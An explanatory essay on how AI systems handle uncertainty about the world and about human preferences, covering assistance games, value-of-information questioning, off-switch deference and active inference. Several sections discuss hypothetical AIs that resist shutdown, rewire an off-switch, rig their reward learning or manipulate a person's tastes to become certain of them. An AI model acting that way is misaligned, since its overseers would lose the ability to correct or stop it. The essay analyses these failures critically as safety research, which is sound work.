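The assistant asks about meat and picks the napkins at random. An agent that wanted only to reduce its uncertainty about her preferences would ask about the napkins first. The assistant also stops asking about meat once it thinks the chance that she has given up meat is below about 3%. The answer is then worth less to her than the nuisance of being asked, so the assistant cooks the beef while still slightly unsure.

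Decision theorists call this quantity the value of information. For a question $q$ with possible answers $y$, it is

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid y]\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built language-model agents that estimate this number for several possible questions, subtract a penalty for asking, and act as soon as no question is worth its penalty. They compared these agents with others that kept asking until their confidence passed a hand-tuned threshold. In one pair of tasks, identifying an animal was worth 1 point and identifying a disease was worth 10, a difference in stakes that a confidence threshold ignores. The value-of-information agents matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

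*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested the contrast more directly. It treated conversation as an assistance game and gave its assistant, REVOIR, a similar rule. It compared REVOIR with an assistant that chose questions by information gain, balanced against a penalty for asking, and another that kept asking until its uncertainty, measured as entropy, had fallen far enough. With GPT-5.4-mini answering ambiguous questions, all three were about equally accurate, but the other two asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many clarifying questions as REVOIR. In a simulated kitchen where users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied about half of those preferences, nearly matching an assistant that always asked, with one-eleventh as many questions.

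REVOIR also asked fewer questions when users could correct it afterwards, since a correction can supply the same information as an answer. Models left to reason in their own way were much worse at this. They asked for few clarifications, and generally even fewer when given more time to think. The users in these experiments were simulated, so the results don't show how real people would respond to the questions.

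M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, did test an assistant on people. They took detailed descriptions of images, hid some details, and trained a small language model to question a simulated user who knew the full description and might run out of patience. The model's reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in its final description, so it earned nothing for finding out a detail and then leaving it out. In 456 sessions with 76 people, the trained assistant helped them match a reference image more closely, with fewer questions and in less time.

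### Building a house from a hidden plan

An assistant can also learn without asking anything. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained one to help a player build a house in a version of the block-building game Minecraft. Only the player sees the plan. The space has 1,100 locations and more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible plans, whereas earlier studies of assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The player and assistant share a reward of +1 for each correct change to the blocks and −1 for each wrong one.

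With a standard training method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing, because it didn't know the plan and got most of its early guesses wrong. AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network predicts which block the plan requires at each location and what the player will do next, and a search procedure adapted from AlphaZero uses these predictions to choose moves. Training penalises the network for giving the true plan a low probability, while the search looks for moves that get the house built, so reducing uncertainty improves the assistant's beliefs and is not its goal.

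The researchers compared it with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper. These are the results with a simulated player:

| | House completed | Player's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player alone | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| With the imitating assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| With AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players also needed fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed by how it responded to corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high, the player broke a single block, and the assistant removed the other extra blocks.

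This shows that an assistant in a fairly complicated task can treat human intervention as evidence about what the person wants. But the player was correcting a wall, and nobody tried to switch the assistant off. While working on the standard method, Laidlaw and colleagues also tried a variant that rewarded the assistant only for its own moves. They warn that such an assistant might have an incentive to stop the player from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

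### When knowing becomes the goal

Suppose a designer instead gives the dinner assistant the final goal of being as certain as possible about its owner's preferences. The consequences below follow from that goal and are not experimental findings.

The Quanta paraphrase accidentally described this machine. As with the letters in the attic, it has no reason to act on her answers or to avoid bothering her with questions. Once it knows that she eats meat, it would cook for her only if doing so would reveal more about her tastes.

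When the serving assistant stops asking about meat, at a 3% chance, the certainty seeker keeps asking, because it can still gain about 0.19 bits from that question and a whole bit from asking about the napkins. Russell points out in the podcast that a person who doesn't reply may be unhappy with the questions. That gives the serving assistant a reason to leave her alone, but the certainty seeker could record her annoyance as one more preference and go on to read her messages or watch her through a camera.

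An assistant whose goal is to reduce its uncertainty about a person's tastes might do so more easily by changing them than by keeping up with them. Suppose that each evening she wants one of eight dishes, all equally likely. That creates 3 bits of new uncertainty every day, which the assistant can remove only by asking again. If it got her used to choosing between two equally likely dishes, there would be 1 bit a day. If she came to want porridge every night, there would be none, and the assistant would know her tastes perfectly because they had narrowed to a single dish.

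Recommender systems can also benefit from making people predictable, but one whose goal is clicks would stop simplifying people's tastes if that stopped producing clicks. A system whose goal is to be certain about what people want would continue, because making people more predictable directly increases its certainty.

### Learning that the learner can steer

An assistant that really tries to satisfy preferences can also interfere with them, if its own actions help determine which preferences it ends up serving. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn their reward function, the rule that scores outcomes, while already acting to maximise it. They define two ways in which this can go wrong:

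- Learning is *riggable* if the agent's choice of actions can change which reward function it should expect, on average, to end up with.
- Learning is *influenceable* if the reward function is not simply a fact about the world that the agent is finding out. All riggable learning is influenceable, but some influenceable learning is not riggable.

The paper's main example is a child choosing a career by asking a parent, modeled as a robot on a small grid. Money lies one step north of the robot and is worth 10 if the robot should be a banker. A stethoscope lies one step south and is worth 1 if it should be a doctor. The robot's father is one step west and its mother is two steps east, and each step subtracts 0.1 from the robot's score. The robot adopts whichever career the first parent it asks recommends. If it asks neither, it treats the two careers as equally likely. For comparison, the paper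 treats the mother's answer as correct.

| What the parents would say | What the robot does | Score it expects | Its score by the mother's answer | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", and the robot knows this | Asks its mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", and the robot knows this | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
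| The robot has no idea | Asks its father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the robot already knows what its mother will say, so it learns nothing from her answer. It walks over to her anyway, because banking becomes its official goal only when it hears her say "banker". Going straight to the money would be better whichever career was right.

In the second row, the robot knows that either parent would tell it to be a doctor. It avoids asking, because an official 50% chance of being a banker lets it count half the value of the money (0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9). The robot deliberately stays uncertain here because it seeks or avoids certainty depending on which gives it a goal that is easier to achieve.

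The learning process in the third row is influenceable but not riggable. Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, so the robot cannot favour one career by choosing whom to ask. But its choice determines which parent's opinion counts, and it picks its father only because he is closer.

Armstrong and colleagues propose making the goal depend on something the agent cannot affect. They imagine telling an agent to maximise whatever reward function someone will put in an envelope an hour from now. The agent could write its own reward function and put that in the envelope. But if the instruction refers to the reward function that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by doing this.

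For the dinner assistant, the corresponding goal would be to satisfy the tastes its owner would have had without it. If its goal were to satisfy whatever she wants next year, it might teach her to love porridge, which is cheap and hard to get wrong. The same change of goal would remove the certainty seeker's reason to simplify her tastes, because changing them now would not make it surer of what she would have wanted without it. It still wouldn't cook, though, and it could keep questioning her indefinitely.

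Armstrong and colleagues think that any learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. To rule out rigging, designers have to define in advance exactly what counts as evidence of someone's preferences, and they lose much of their ability to correct that definition later.

### How ordinary learning wears deference away

An assistant that never manipulates anyone will still defer less as it learns more. In the earlier off-switch example, an action is worth either +10 or −20 to a human, and the robot waits for her only if her error rate is low enough. Suppose the robot keeps finding evidence that is three times as likely if the action is good as if it is bad:

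| Pieces of evidence | Probability that the action is good | Highest human error rate at which the robot waits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 46% |
| 1 | 88% | 22% |
| 2 | 95% | 9% |
| 3 | 98% | 3% |

The robot is working properly, and its goal stays the same throughout. If the evidence is sound, it is even desirable for the robot to defer less. But misleading evidence reduces deference just as effectively.

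### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an AI that can learn what people want will eventually have learned all it can. From then on, it has no more reason to defer than an AI that had a fixed goal from the start. If it can foresee this, it may resist being switched off even while it is still uncertain.

In the article's example, an AI thinks one of three utility functions is the true one. It starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button, and concludes that the true function must be the second or the third. Suppose fully pursuing the right function would score 100, a compromise between the remaining two would score 50, and people left to themselves would score 60. The AI then prefers to be shut down, because the people know which function is right and it doesn't.

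But the AI may also be able to avoid shutdown, study people to learn which function is right, and then pursue that one. If it expects to identify the right function 95% of the time, and scores nothing when it is wrong, its expected score is 95. The uncertainty that made shutdown attractive now gives the AI a reason to keep running and resolve that uncertainty itself.

A designer might try to block this option by making the AI believe that it can never find out which function is right. Arbital answers that the AI had a reason to defer only because it thought people's behaviour depended on the true function, in which case it can learn about the function by watching them. If their behaviour didn't depend on the function, the AI would learn nothing about it from seeing them reach for the button, and so would have no reason to defer.

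In his reply, published by Astral Codex Ten, Russell treats "do nothing and keep observing" as another action in the off-switch game. He sees no problem if that action is guaranteed to be harmless. If it might do harm, perhaps because the AI is blocking a railway line, he argues that the AI has a reason to let people decide. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah takes a similar view in a summary of *Human Compatible* and related papers, writing that it would hardly be catastrophic if a robot disabled its switch and then did nothing until it understood what people want.

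That is reassuring about the waiting period but not about the period afterwards, when the robot acts on its conclusions and people can no longer switch it off. Yudkowsky adds that the AI doesn't have to become certain before it acts. It stops investigating once it expects that further evidence won't be worth the trouble of getting it, just as the assistant stopped asking about meat.

### Errors that no answer can correct

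If the AI's final conclusion is right, the programmers have little to fear from its refusing to shut down. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, studies what happens when a programming error makes the conclusion wrong. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for assistance games.)

In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 to a human, and a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The AI doesn't know which, but it can learn from the human's instructions. There is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error, in which case the AI believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

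The faulty AI is still uncertain about what she wants. But it prefers the risky action in both cases it considers possible, so nothing she says can change its decision, and her instructions have no value to it. In 5% of all cases, it takes the action when the true value is −50, which lowers the average by 2.5 and leaves it below zero even if everything else goes perfectly.

Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty AI has no incentive to obey it. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the command, the human can ask for the safe action and shut the AI down if it does anything else, which gives an average of 0.9. But this fails if the AI can bypass the point where the command works. Giving the AI a large reward for shutting down also fails, because then it shuts down even when it is working properly.

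Carey's example depends on one deliberately simple mistake, and it doesn't show how common such mistakes would be. It does show that uncertainty helps only if the AI is uncertain about the thing it has got wrong. Alexander illustrates this in Astral Codex Ten with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. It asks what the colour is, people truthfully answer "red", and it kills everyone and makes red paperclips. The question was sincere and useful to the AI, but the AI was unsure only about the colour.

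### Is the uncertainty a red herring?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, concludes that the uncertainty in Russell's approach is a "red herring". He argues that a designer who specifies how an AI should learn its goal has, in effect, specified the goal it will end up with, so the approach only restates the original problem of choosing a good goal.

Russell answers a similar charge from Alexander by saying that finding a method can be real progress. Nobody can work out the square root of a trillion-digit number in their head, but a person can write down an algorithm that finds it. Yudkowsky partly agrees, since he thinks a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than a full description of them. But he says nobody knows the right rule, and an AI with a wrong one would not let people replace it.

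Ngo is right that only the AI's conclusions matter once it has finished learning. Until then, its uncertainty affects what it does. The dinner assistant asks about meat because it is unsure, and AssistanceZero takes down a wall after one correction because it was never sure how high the wall should be. If people's preferences are as numerous and changeable as Russell thinks, this learning could take a long time. How safe the AI is during that time depends on whether it is still unsure about the things that matter most.

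Russell accepts that an AI which is rightly certain need not defer, but he objects that his critics assume an AI that is completely certain of something terrible. He says this could happen only if its designers had given zero probability to every goal except covering the universe in paperclips of one colour or another. According to Shah, *Human Compatible* recommends never giving any possibility zero probability, and suggests starting with simple hypotheses about what people want and adding more complicated ones when the simple ones explain the evidence badly.

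An AI can still learn from evidence that a hypothesis is true, even if it first considers the hypothesis very unlikely. Suppose it gives a true hypothesis a probability of 1 in 1,000 and then sees ten independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. The probability rises to 98%. A probability of zero would stay at zero after any amount of evidence.

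But the reply also assumes that the AI interprets the evidence correctly. Alexander rewrote his article several times, frowning and cursing at the keyboard. An AI that took all behaviour as a guide to what people want might decide that he enjoys deleting paragraphs, and watching him longer would make it more certain. Shah notes that a wrong model of how preferences affect behaviour could cause the same problem as a wrong starting belief.

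Good evidence can also be ambiguous. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves that an assistant can remain uncertain of the true goal even after watching a perfectly rational person, if her best action also suits another goal. Suppose the dinner assistant thinks its owner is equally likely to be a vegetarian or someone who eats everything and picks dishes at random. She chooses the vegetable dish over the meat one. A vegetarian would always do that, and someone picking at random would do it half the time, so the probability that she is a vegetarian rises only to two thirds. The assistant should keep some doubt, and it will if it has considered both explanations.

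Russell argues that the AI's beliefs need not be perfect. If it ends up with a utility function 0.1% different from the true one, meaning that people still get 99.9% of the benefit they could have had, they will probably be far better off than they would be on their own. Alexander uses the same figure to make the opposite point, that an AI whose values are off by 0.1% still won't let anyone switch it off. Both can be true. But Russell measures the error by how much people lose, and a small mistake in describing what they want, such as the single wrong sign in Carey's faulty program, can make them lose far more than 0.1%.

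Shah thinks it is quite a strong claim that designers couldn't give an AI even a reasonable starting belief. He also sees practical difficulties with Russell's proposal, since considering so many hypotheses may take too much computation and it isn't clear how the method would cope with changing preferences. Carey objects that people need a shutdown button for cases where the designers have made a mistake. A button that works only if the AI's starting beliefs include the truth could fail in just those cases.

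## Can one system use both ideas, and how can a reader tell which one a proposal relies on?

A designer can combine the two ideas, because what a person wants can be one of the things an agent is uncertain about. An active inference agent that infers from a damp patch whether the roof leaks could also infer from the owner's raised eyebrow whether she wants to keep her letters. Whether the agent then keeps the letters depends on how the designer connects that inference to its choice of actions.

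### A person's preferences inside the agent's model

Da Costa, Gavenčiak, Friston and colleagues (2024) sketch such a design in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*. In active inference, an agent's model of the world also contains its preferences, so they propose that an AI should learn people's models of the world. It would then know what people prefer and act to bring that about. They call an AI that models other minds "empathetic", and expect it to be curious about people and to ask them questions.

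The AI also needs a measure of how well someone is doing, and the proposal bases this on surprise. It defines harm to a person as how surprising her experience is under her own model, and her well-being as the negative of that number. An evening to which her model gave a probability of 1/1,000 would count as about 10 bits of harm. An unexpected prize need not count as harm, because in active inference her model describes how things should go for her, so a welcome prize is treated as probable however rarely it comes. The AI would then have to work out which of her expectations are wishes. If it got this wrong, someone who had learned to expect bad treatment could seem to be doing well while being treated badly.

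To illustrate, Da Costa and colleagues write a version of Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. Their robot has one built-in preference, for people to suffer little harm. It would learn to obey, because ignoring orders usually harms people. If it concluded that an order was bad for someone, it would do what it thought was better for that person, possibly without their knowledge. Da Costa and colleagues suggest limiting what such robots can do until they understand people well enough.

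They also say that empathy alone does not make an AI safe. A rival could use a good model of someone to deceive her, and a benevolent AI might deceive her for her own good. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) raises the related problem that measuring success by satisfied preferences can't distinguish an AI that respects people from one that changes what they want. Da Costa and colleagues' design is conceptual because it needs agents that can learn the model of a mind built differently from their own, and they say nobody has developed such agents yet.

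### What the agent needs in order to defer

The attic assistant that preferred a clear attic asked the owner about her letters and threw them away regardless. Suppose the designer instead gives it a preference about the owner, assigning a probability of 0.9 to her being pleased with the result and 0.1 to her being displeased. The assistant still thinks there is an 80% chance that she wants the letters gone, and it is about to throw them away when she says "stop".

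The system's next action depends on how it interprets the word. It chooses the action with the lower score. The scores below leave out information gain because her reaction will reveal her wishes whichever action it takes.

| How the assistant interprets "stop" | Chance that she wants the letters gone | Throw them away | Leave them |
|---|---|---|---|
| As noise, equally likely whatever she wants | 80% | 0.79 | 2.69 |
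| As nine times likelier if she wants to keep them | 31% | 2.35 | 1.13 |

The assistant keeps the letters only in the lower row. To do so, it must aim to satisfy her preferences and treat her correction as evidence about what they are. Clark likewise expects an agent that is uncertain of its objective to defer only if its uncertainty is calibrated and people's interventions are rational. Even when both conditions hold, the agent will still defer less as it learns more, like the robot in an assistance game.

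### When information outvotes the person

Expected free energy also scores information directly, unlike an assistance game. In the First Law design, it is the sum of risk and ambiguity. Risk is the gap between a person's predicted and preferred well-being, and ambiguity is high when the robot can't tell how that person is doing.

Suppose a woman could spend the evening at home or with friends. At home, the robot has a camera that is right nine times in ten about whether she is happy. With friends, the robot could only guess. She is 80% likely to be happy at home and 90% likely with friends, and the designer has set the robot's preferred probability of her being happy at 90%.

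| Where she spends the evening | Risk | Ambiguity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At home | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| With friends | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The robot prefers that she stay at home because that option has the lower total. She is less likely to be happy there, but the robot can more easily tell how she feels. Da Costa and colleagues don't discuss such a case, but this preference follows from their formula.

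A weighted sum shows the general problem. Let $U$ be the expected value of a plan to the human, $I$ the number of bits the agent expects to learn, and $\lambda$ (lambda) the weight the designer puts on each bit:

$$\text{score} = U + \lambda I$$

In the off-switch example, the robot could rewire the switch so that a press only sent it a message. Suppose that after a press it would drop the action but keep running and watching the human, an outcome worth −20 to her. The rewired switch is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 to her on average, compared with 7 for the working one. The robot learns 0.88 bits from her decision with either switch. If it expects to learn another 100 bits by staying on, it expects to learn about 71 bits in total with the working switch and 101 with the rewired one.

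| Weight on each bit | Score with the working switch | Score with the rewired switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 42.4 | 51.4 |

The robot rewires the switch once the weight exceeds 0.2. If it expected to learn 10,000 more bits, a weight of 0.002 would be enough. A weight that looks safe in a short test may therefore be unsafe in a robot that runs for years.

The simplest remedy is to set the weight to zero, so that the robot seeks information only when doing so helps the human. The robot can still be very good at learning, as AssistanceZero was when it helped build a house from a plan it couldn't see. A designer who wants some curiosity for its own sake could have the robot choose the most informative plan among those that are equally good for the human.

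### Strong preferences and unfamiliar plans

Making the agent's preferences stronger also reduces the influence of information, but it affects what the agent learns. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, tested this in a three-by-three grid. The agents started in one corner and had to reach the opposite one, without knowing at first where each move would take them. Of the 256 possible four-move plans, six reached the goal.

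Some agents had a hard preference, which put nearly all the probability on one square, and others had a soft preference, which also gave some probability to nearby squares. The researchers also shaped some agents' preferences by giving them a separate target for each step. They tested ten agents of each kind and gave each agent 200 attempts.

All agents with hard, shaped preferences reached the goal on every attempt from the eighth onward. Those with soft, shaped preferences took longer to learn and still failed occasionally. The success rate of agents without shaped preferences fell sharply around the fiftieth attempt and then recovered, and at least 60% of them succeeded on most later attempts. But these agents discovered all six routes, while those with shaped preferences kept to one. Torresan and colleagues suggest that agents without shaped preferences might therefore cope better if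 something blocked a route.

The unshaped agents also tended to favour plans they had rarely tried, partly because of how the risk term works. Suppose an agent gives the goal square a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight squares 0.01. If it knows that a move leads to a wrong square, the risk is 6.64 bits. If it has no idea where the move leads, the risk is only 2.75 bits, because a prediction spread over all nine squares includes the goal. A familiar route that reaches the goal on its fourth move passes through three wrong squares, so its total risk is about 20 bits. Four completely unfamiliar moves score better on this measure, with a total risk of 11 bits.

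The agents often succeeded anyway, because they chose each move by a weighted vote of all their plans rather than the top-ranked one alone. But the result weakens Da Costa and colleagues' claim that expected free energy would make agents with combined designs cautious. An agent that wanted to please someone could find an untried way of treating her attractive just because it didn't know how she would react. The test used a three-by-three grid with no people in it, so it can't show how often this would happen.

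Torresan and colleagues compare choosing a preference distribution to designing a reward function. Even if an agent infers what people want, someone still has to specify that it should satisfy those wants.

### A gatekeeper for cars

*Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) applies free energy to another system's plans. A separate program, the gatekeeper, simulates what an AI is about to do, scores the likely results against the preferences of the people affected, and intervenes when the risk is too high. The AI does not see those preferences, which makes them harder for it to exploit.

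The tests used a simulated highway with 24 cars. Half were background traffic, and the other half could drive aggressively or defensively. In separate tests, gatekeepers controlled none, four or all of those twelve cars. Every five steps, each gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures, averaged its risk estimate with those of nearby gatekeepers, and switched its car to defensive driving if the average was too high.

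Across 1,200 simulations of each arrangement, twelve gatekeepers kept crashes close to the level of constant defensive driving for the first half of the run, but not afterwards. During that half, the cars were also nearly as fast as aggressive ones. Twelve gatekeepers did better than either fixed style on a combined measure of speed, crashes and safe distance. Four gatekeepers led to slightly fewer crashes than aggressive driving alone.

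These results support looking ahead before intervening, but they are not evidence for free energy. The simulation let the gatekeepers see everything relevant, so the researchers dropped the entropy terms, and the remaining formula was ordinary expected utility with less weight on later events. The researchers also assumed that the gatekeepers' preferences were accurate. According to the paper, the framework allows for uncertainty about both the world and people's preferences, but the experiment didn't test either kind.

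The full version of their formula includes a weight that balances preferences against entropy, which a designer can set by specifying how desirable the best and worst results are. The designer can also choose whether learning improves or worsens the score. They recommend penalising learning where safety matters and surprises are unwelcome, but that penalty would discourage an agent that should consult people from asking them. In the off-switch example, a penalty of more than 6.8 for each bit learned would make the robot act without waiting for the human.

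### Agents that convince each other

An agent can also infer what someone wants from what other agents tell it. In *Belief sharing*, Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024) simulated active inference agents searching a network of locations for an object. Each agent's sensor was right 80% of the time, and the agents told one another how likely they thought the object was to be at each location.

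In one test, the researchers prevented two agents from moving. Both agents started with the same weak suspicion about where the object was, and they grew steadily more confident without new evidence because each treated the other's opinion as an independent observation. In another test, four agents started convinced that the object was at a particular location. All of them eventually went there and failed to find it, but messages from the other agents outweighed what they had seen.

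A simplified calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose two assistants have read the same note, and each thinks their owner is twice as likely to want to get rid of her letters as to keep them. They exchange odds three times, and each time both multiply their own odds by the other's, so the odds rise from 2:1 to 4:1, then 16:1, then 256:1. The owner then says "stop", which she is nine times likelier to say if she wants to keep the letters. At the original odds, this would have lowered the probability that she wants to get rid of them to 18%. After the three exchanges, it lowers the probability only to 97%, and the assistants ignore her.

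Çatal and colleagues fixed both problems by having the agents share what their latest observation implied instead of their overall conclusion. In the example, the assistants have no new observations to share, so their odds stay at 2 to 1. Agents found the object about equally often with either method across all combinations of starting positions, so a test that measured only success could miss the danger. Scoring an AI on its own certainty would favor the faulty method.

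### Scientist AI and honest calibration

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use uncertainty in a third way. They propose Scientist AI, a system that would estimate how likely claims are to be true without pursuing any goal in the world.

One part of the system would produce theories that could explain the data. It would weight each theory by how well it fits and how short it is, with each extra bit needed to state the theory halving its starting weight. The other part, a neural network, would answer questions by averaging over the theories according to their weights. Suppose two theories about a new solvent fit the data equally well and are equally long, but one implies that the solvent is harmless and the other gives a 40% chance that it will poison factory workers. The system would report a 20% chance. A network trained in the usual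 way might learn only the theory that the solvent is harmless and report no danger.

The same method applies to instructions. Suppose someone tells a household AI to clear out the attic, and there is a 20% chance that she wants to keep the letters stored there. A Scientist AI could act as a guardrail by estimating the probability that the household AI's plan would cause harm and blocking the plan if that probability exceeded a limit people had set. With a limit of 5%, it would stop the household AI from throwing the letters away. This guardrail considers only the chance of harm, so it may also block many useful actions. An assistant in an assistance game would weigh the possible benefit against the harm, and might ask her whether she wants to keep the letters.

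Bengio and colleagues credit the work on assistance games and want the system to stay suitably uncertain about human intentions. But Scientist AI has no payoff that a person's answer could improve, so its safety doesn't depend on a reason to defer. Like the calibration rewards for language models, its training favours the probability the evidence supports, whether that is 20% or 99%, so certainty isn't its goal either. The training also uses a fixed set of data, so the system can improve its score only by changing its own internal settings.

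Bengio and colleagues explicitly warn against having an AI maximise the long-term accuracy of its predictions. Such an AI might find that good strategies "involve making the world more predictable", like the AI that would prefer a town with no residents. Even an honest forecast can affect events. If a trusted system predicts a run on a bank, customers may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose asking what would happen in an imagined world where the forecast had no effect.

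The plan has several gaps. Training could miss an important theory, and researchers have used the proposed methods only on small, specialised problems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that remains dangerous behind its guardrail. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in its training would directly encourage this. Even if those assumptions hold, someone could still turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent with some goal would do next and then doing it.

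Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropic donors, to develop this alternative. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still being built.

### Four questions for any proposal

All these designs are described in terms of beliefs and information, so a reader needs to ask what role uncertainty plays in each.

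- What is the uncertainty about? The probabilities may concern the next word in a sentence, the position of a particle or a person's wishes. Certainty about one of these says little about the others.
- Is it a score, or a belief that guides action? In a score, the system does better or worse according to how much it knows or how surprised it is. In a belief, the probabilities only help it work out what its actions will achieve.
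- Is reducing it a final goal or a means? One test is whether the system would still want an answer that couldn't change anything it did for anyone, such as which colour of napkin someone slightly prefers after dinner is over.
- What does the system gain when a person says stop? The broken switch is a useful test here: would the system still stop if a press only sent it a message?

| Proposal | What is the uncertainty about? | Score or belief? | Final goal or means? | What does it gain from "stop"? |
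|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance game | What the human wants, and often the world too | Belief | Means | Evidence that its action is bad for her, which it can use to serve her better |
| Active inference with fixed preferences | The world, which may include people's wishes | Both | Partly a final goal | Information, but no reason to obey unless its preferences supply one |
| Active inference with inferred human preferences | The world and what the human wants | Both | Partly a final goal | Evidence about her wishes, which it acts on if its preferences point at hers and information doesn't outweigh them |
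| Curiosity proposal | The universe, including people | Score | Final goal | One more fact about people, at the price of whatever it could have learned by continuing |
| Scientist AI | Which theories are true, including theories of what people mean | Belief, with training that scores its accuracy | Neither | Nothing, but it has no project to protect |

The two rows for active inference are marked "both" because expected free energy uses beliefs to predict results and also counts information gain in the score. When such an agent behaves oddly, Wilson and colleagues would look for mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or wrong assumptions in its model, because its decision rule is always the same. In the attic example, the assistant that ignored "stop" as noise had a faulty model, and the one whose only preference was a clear attic had the wrong preferences.

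A product may combine several of these designs, and the answers can differ for each part. If a company used Scientist AI to check a curious robot's plans, the robot would still have a reason to resist being switched off, even though the checker would not.
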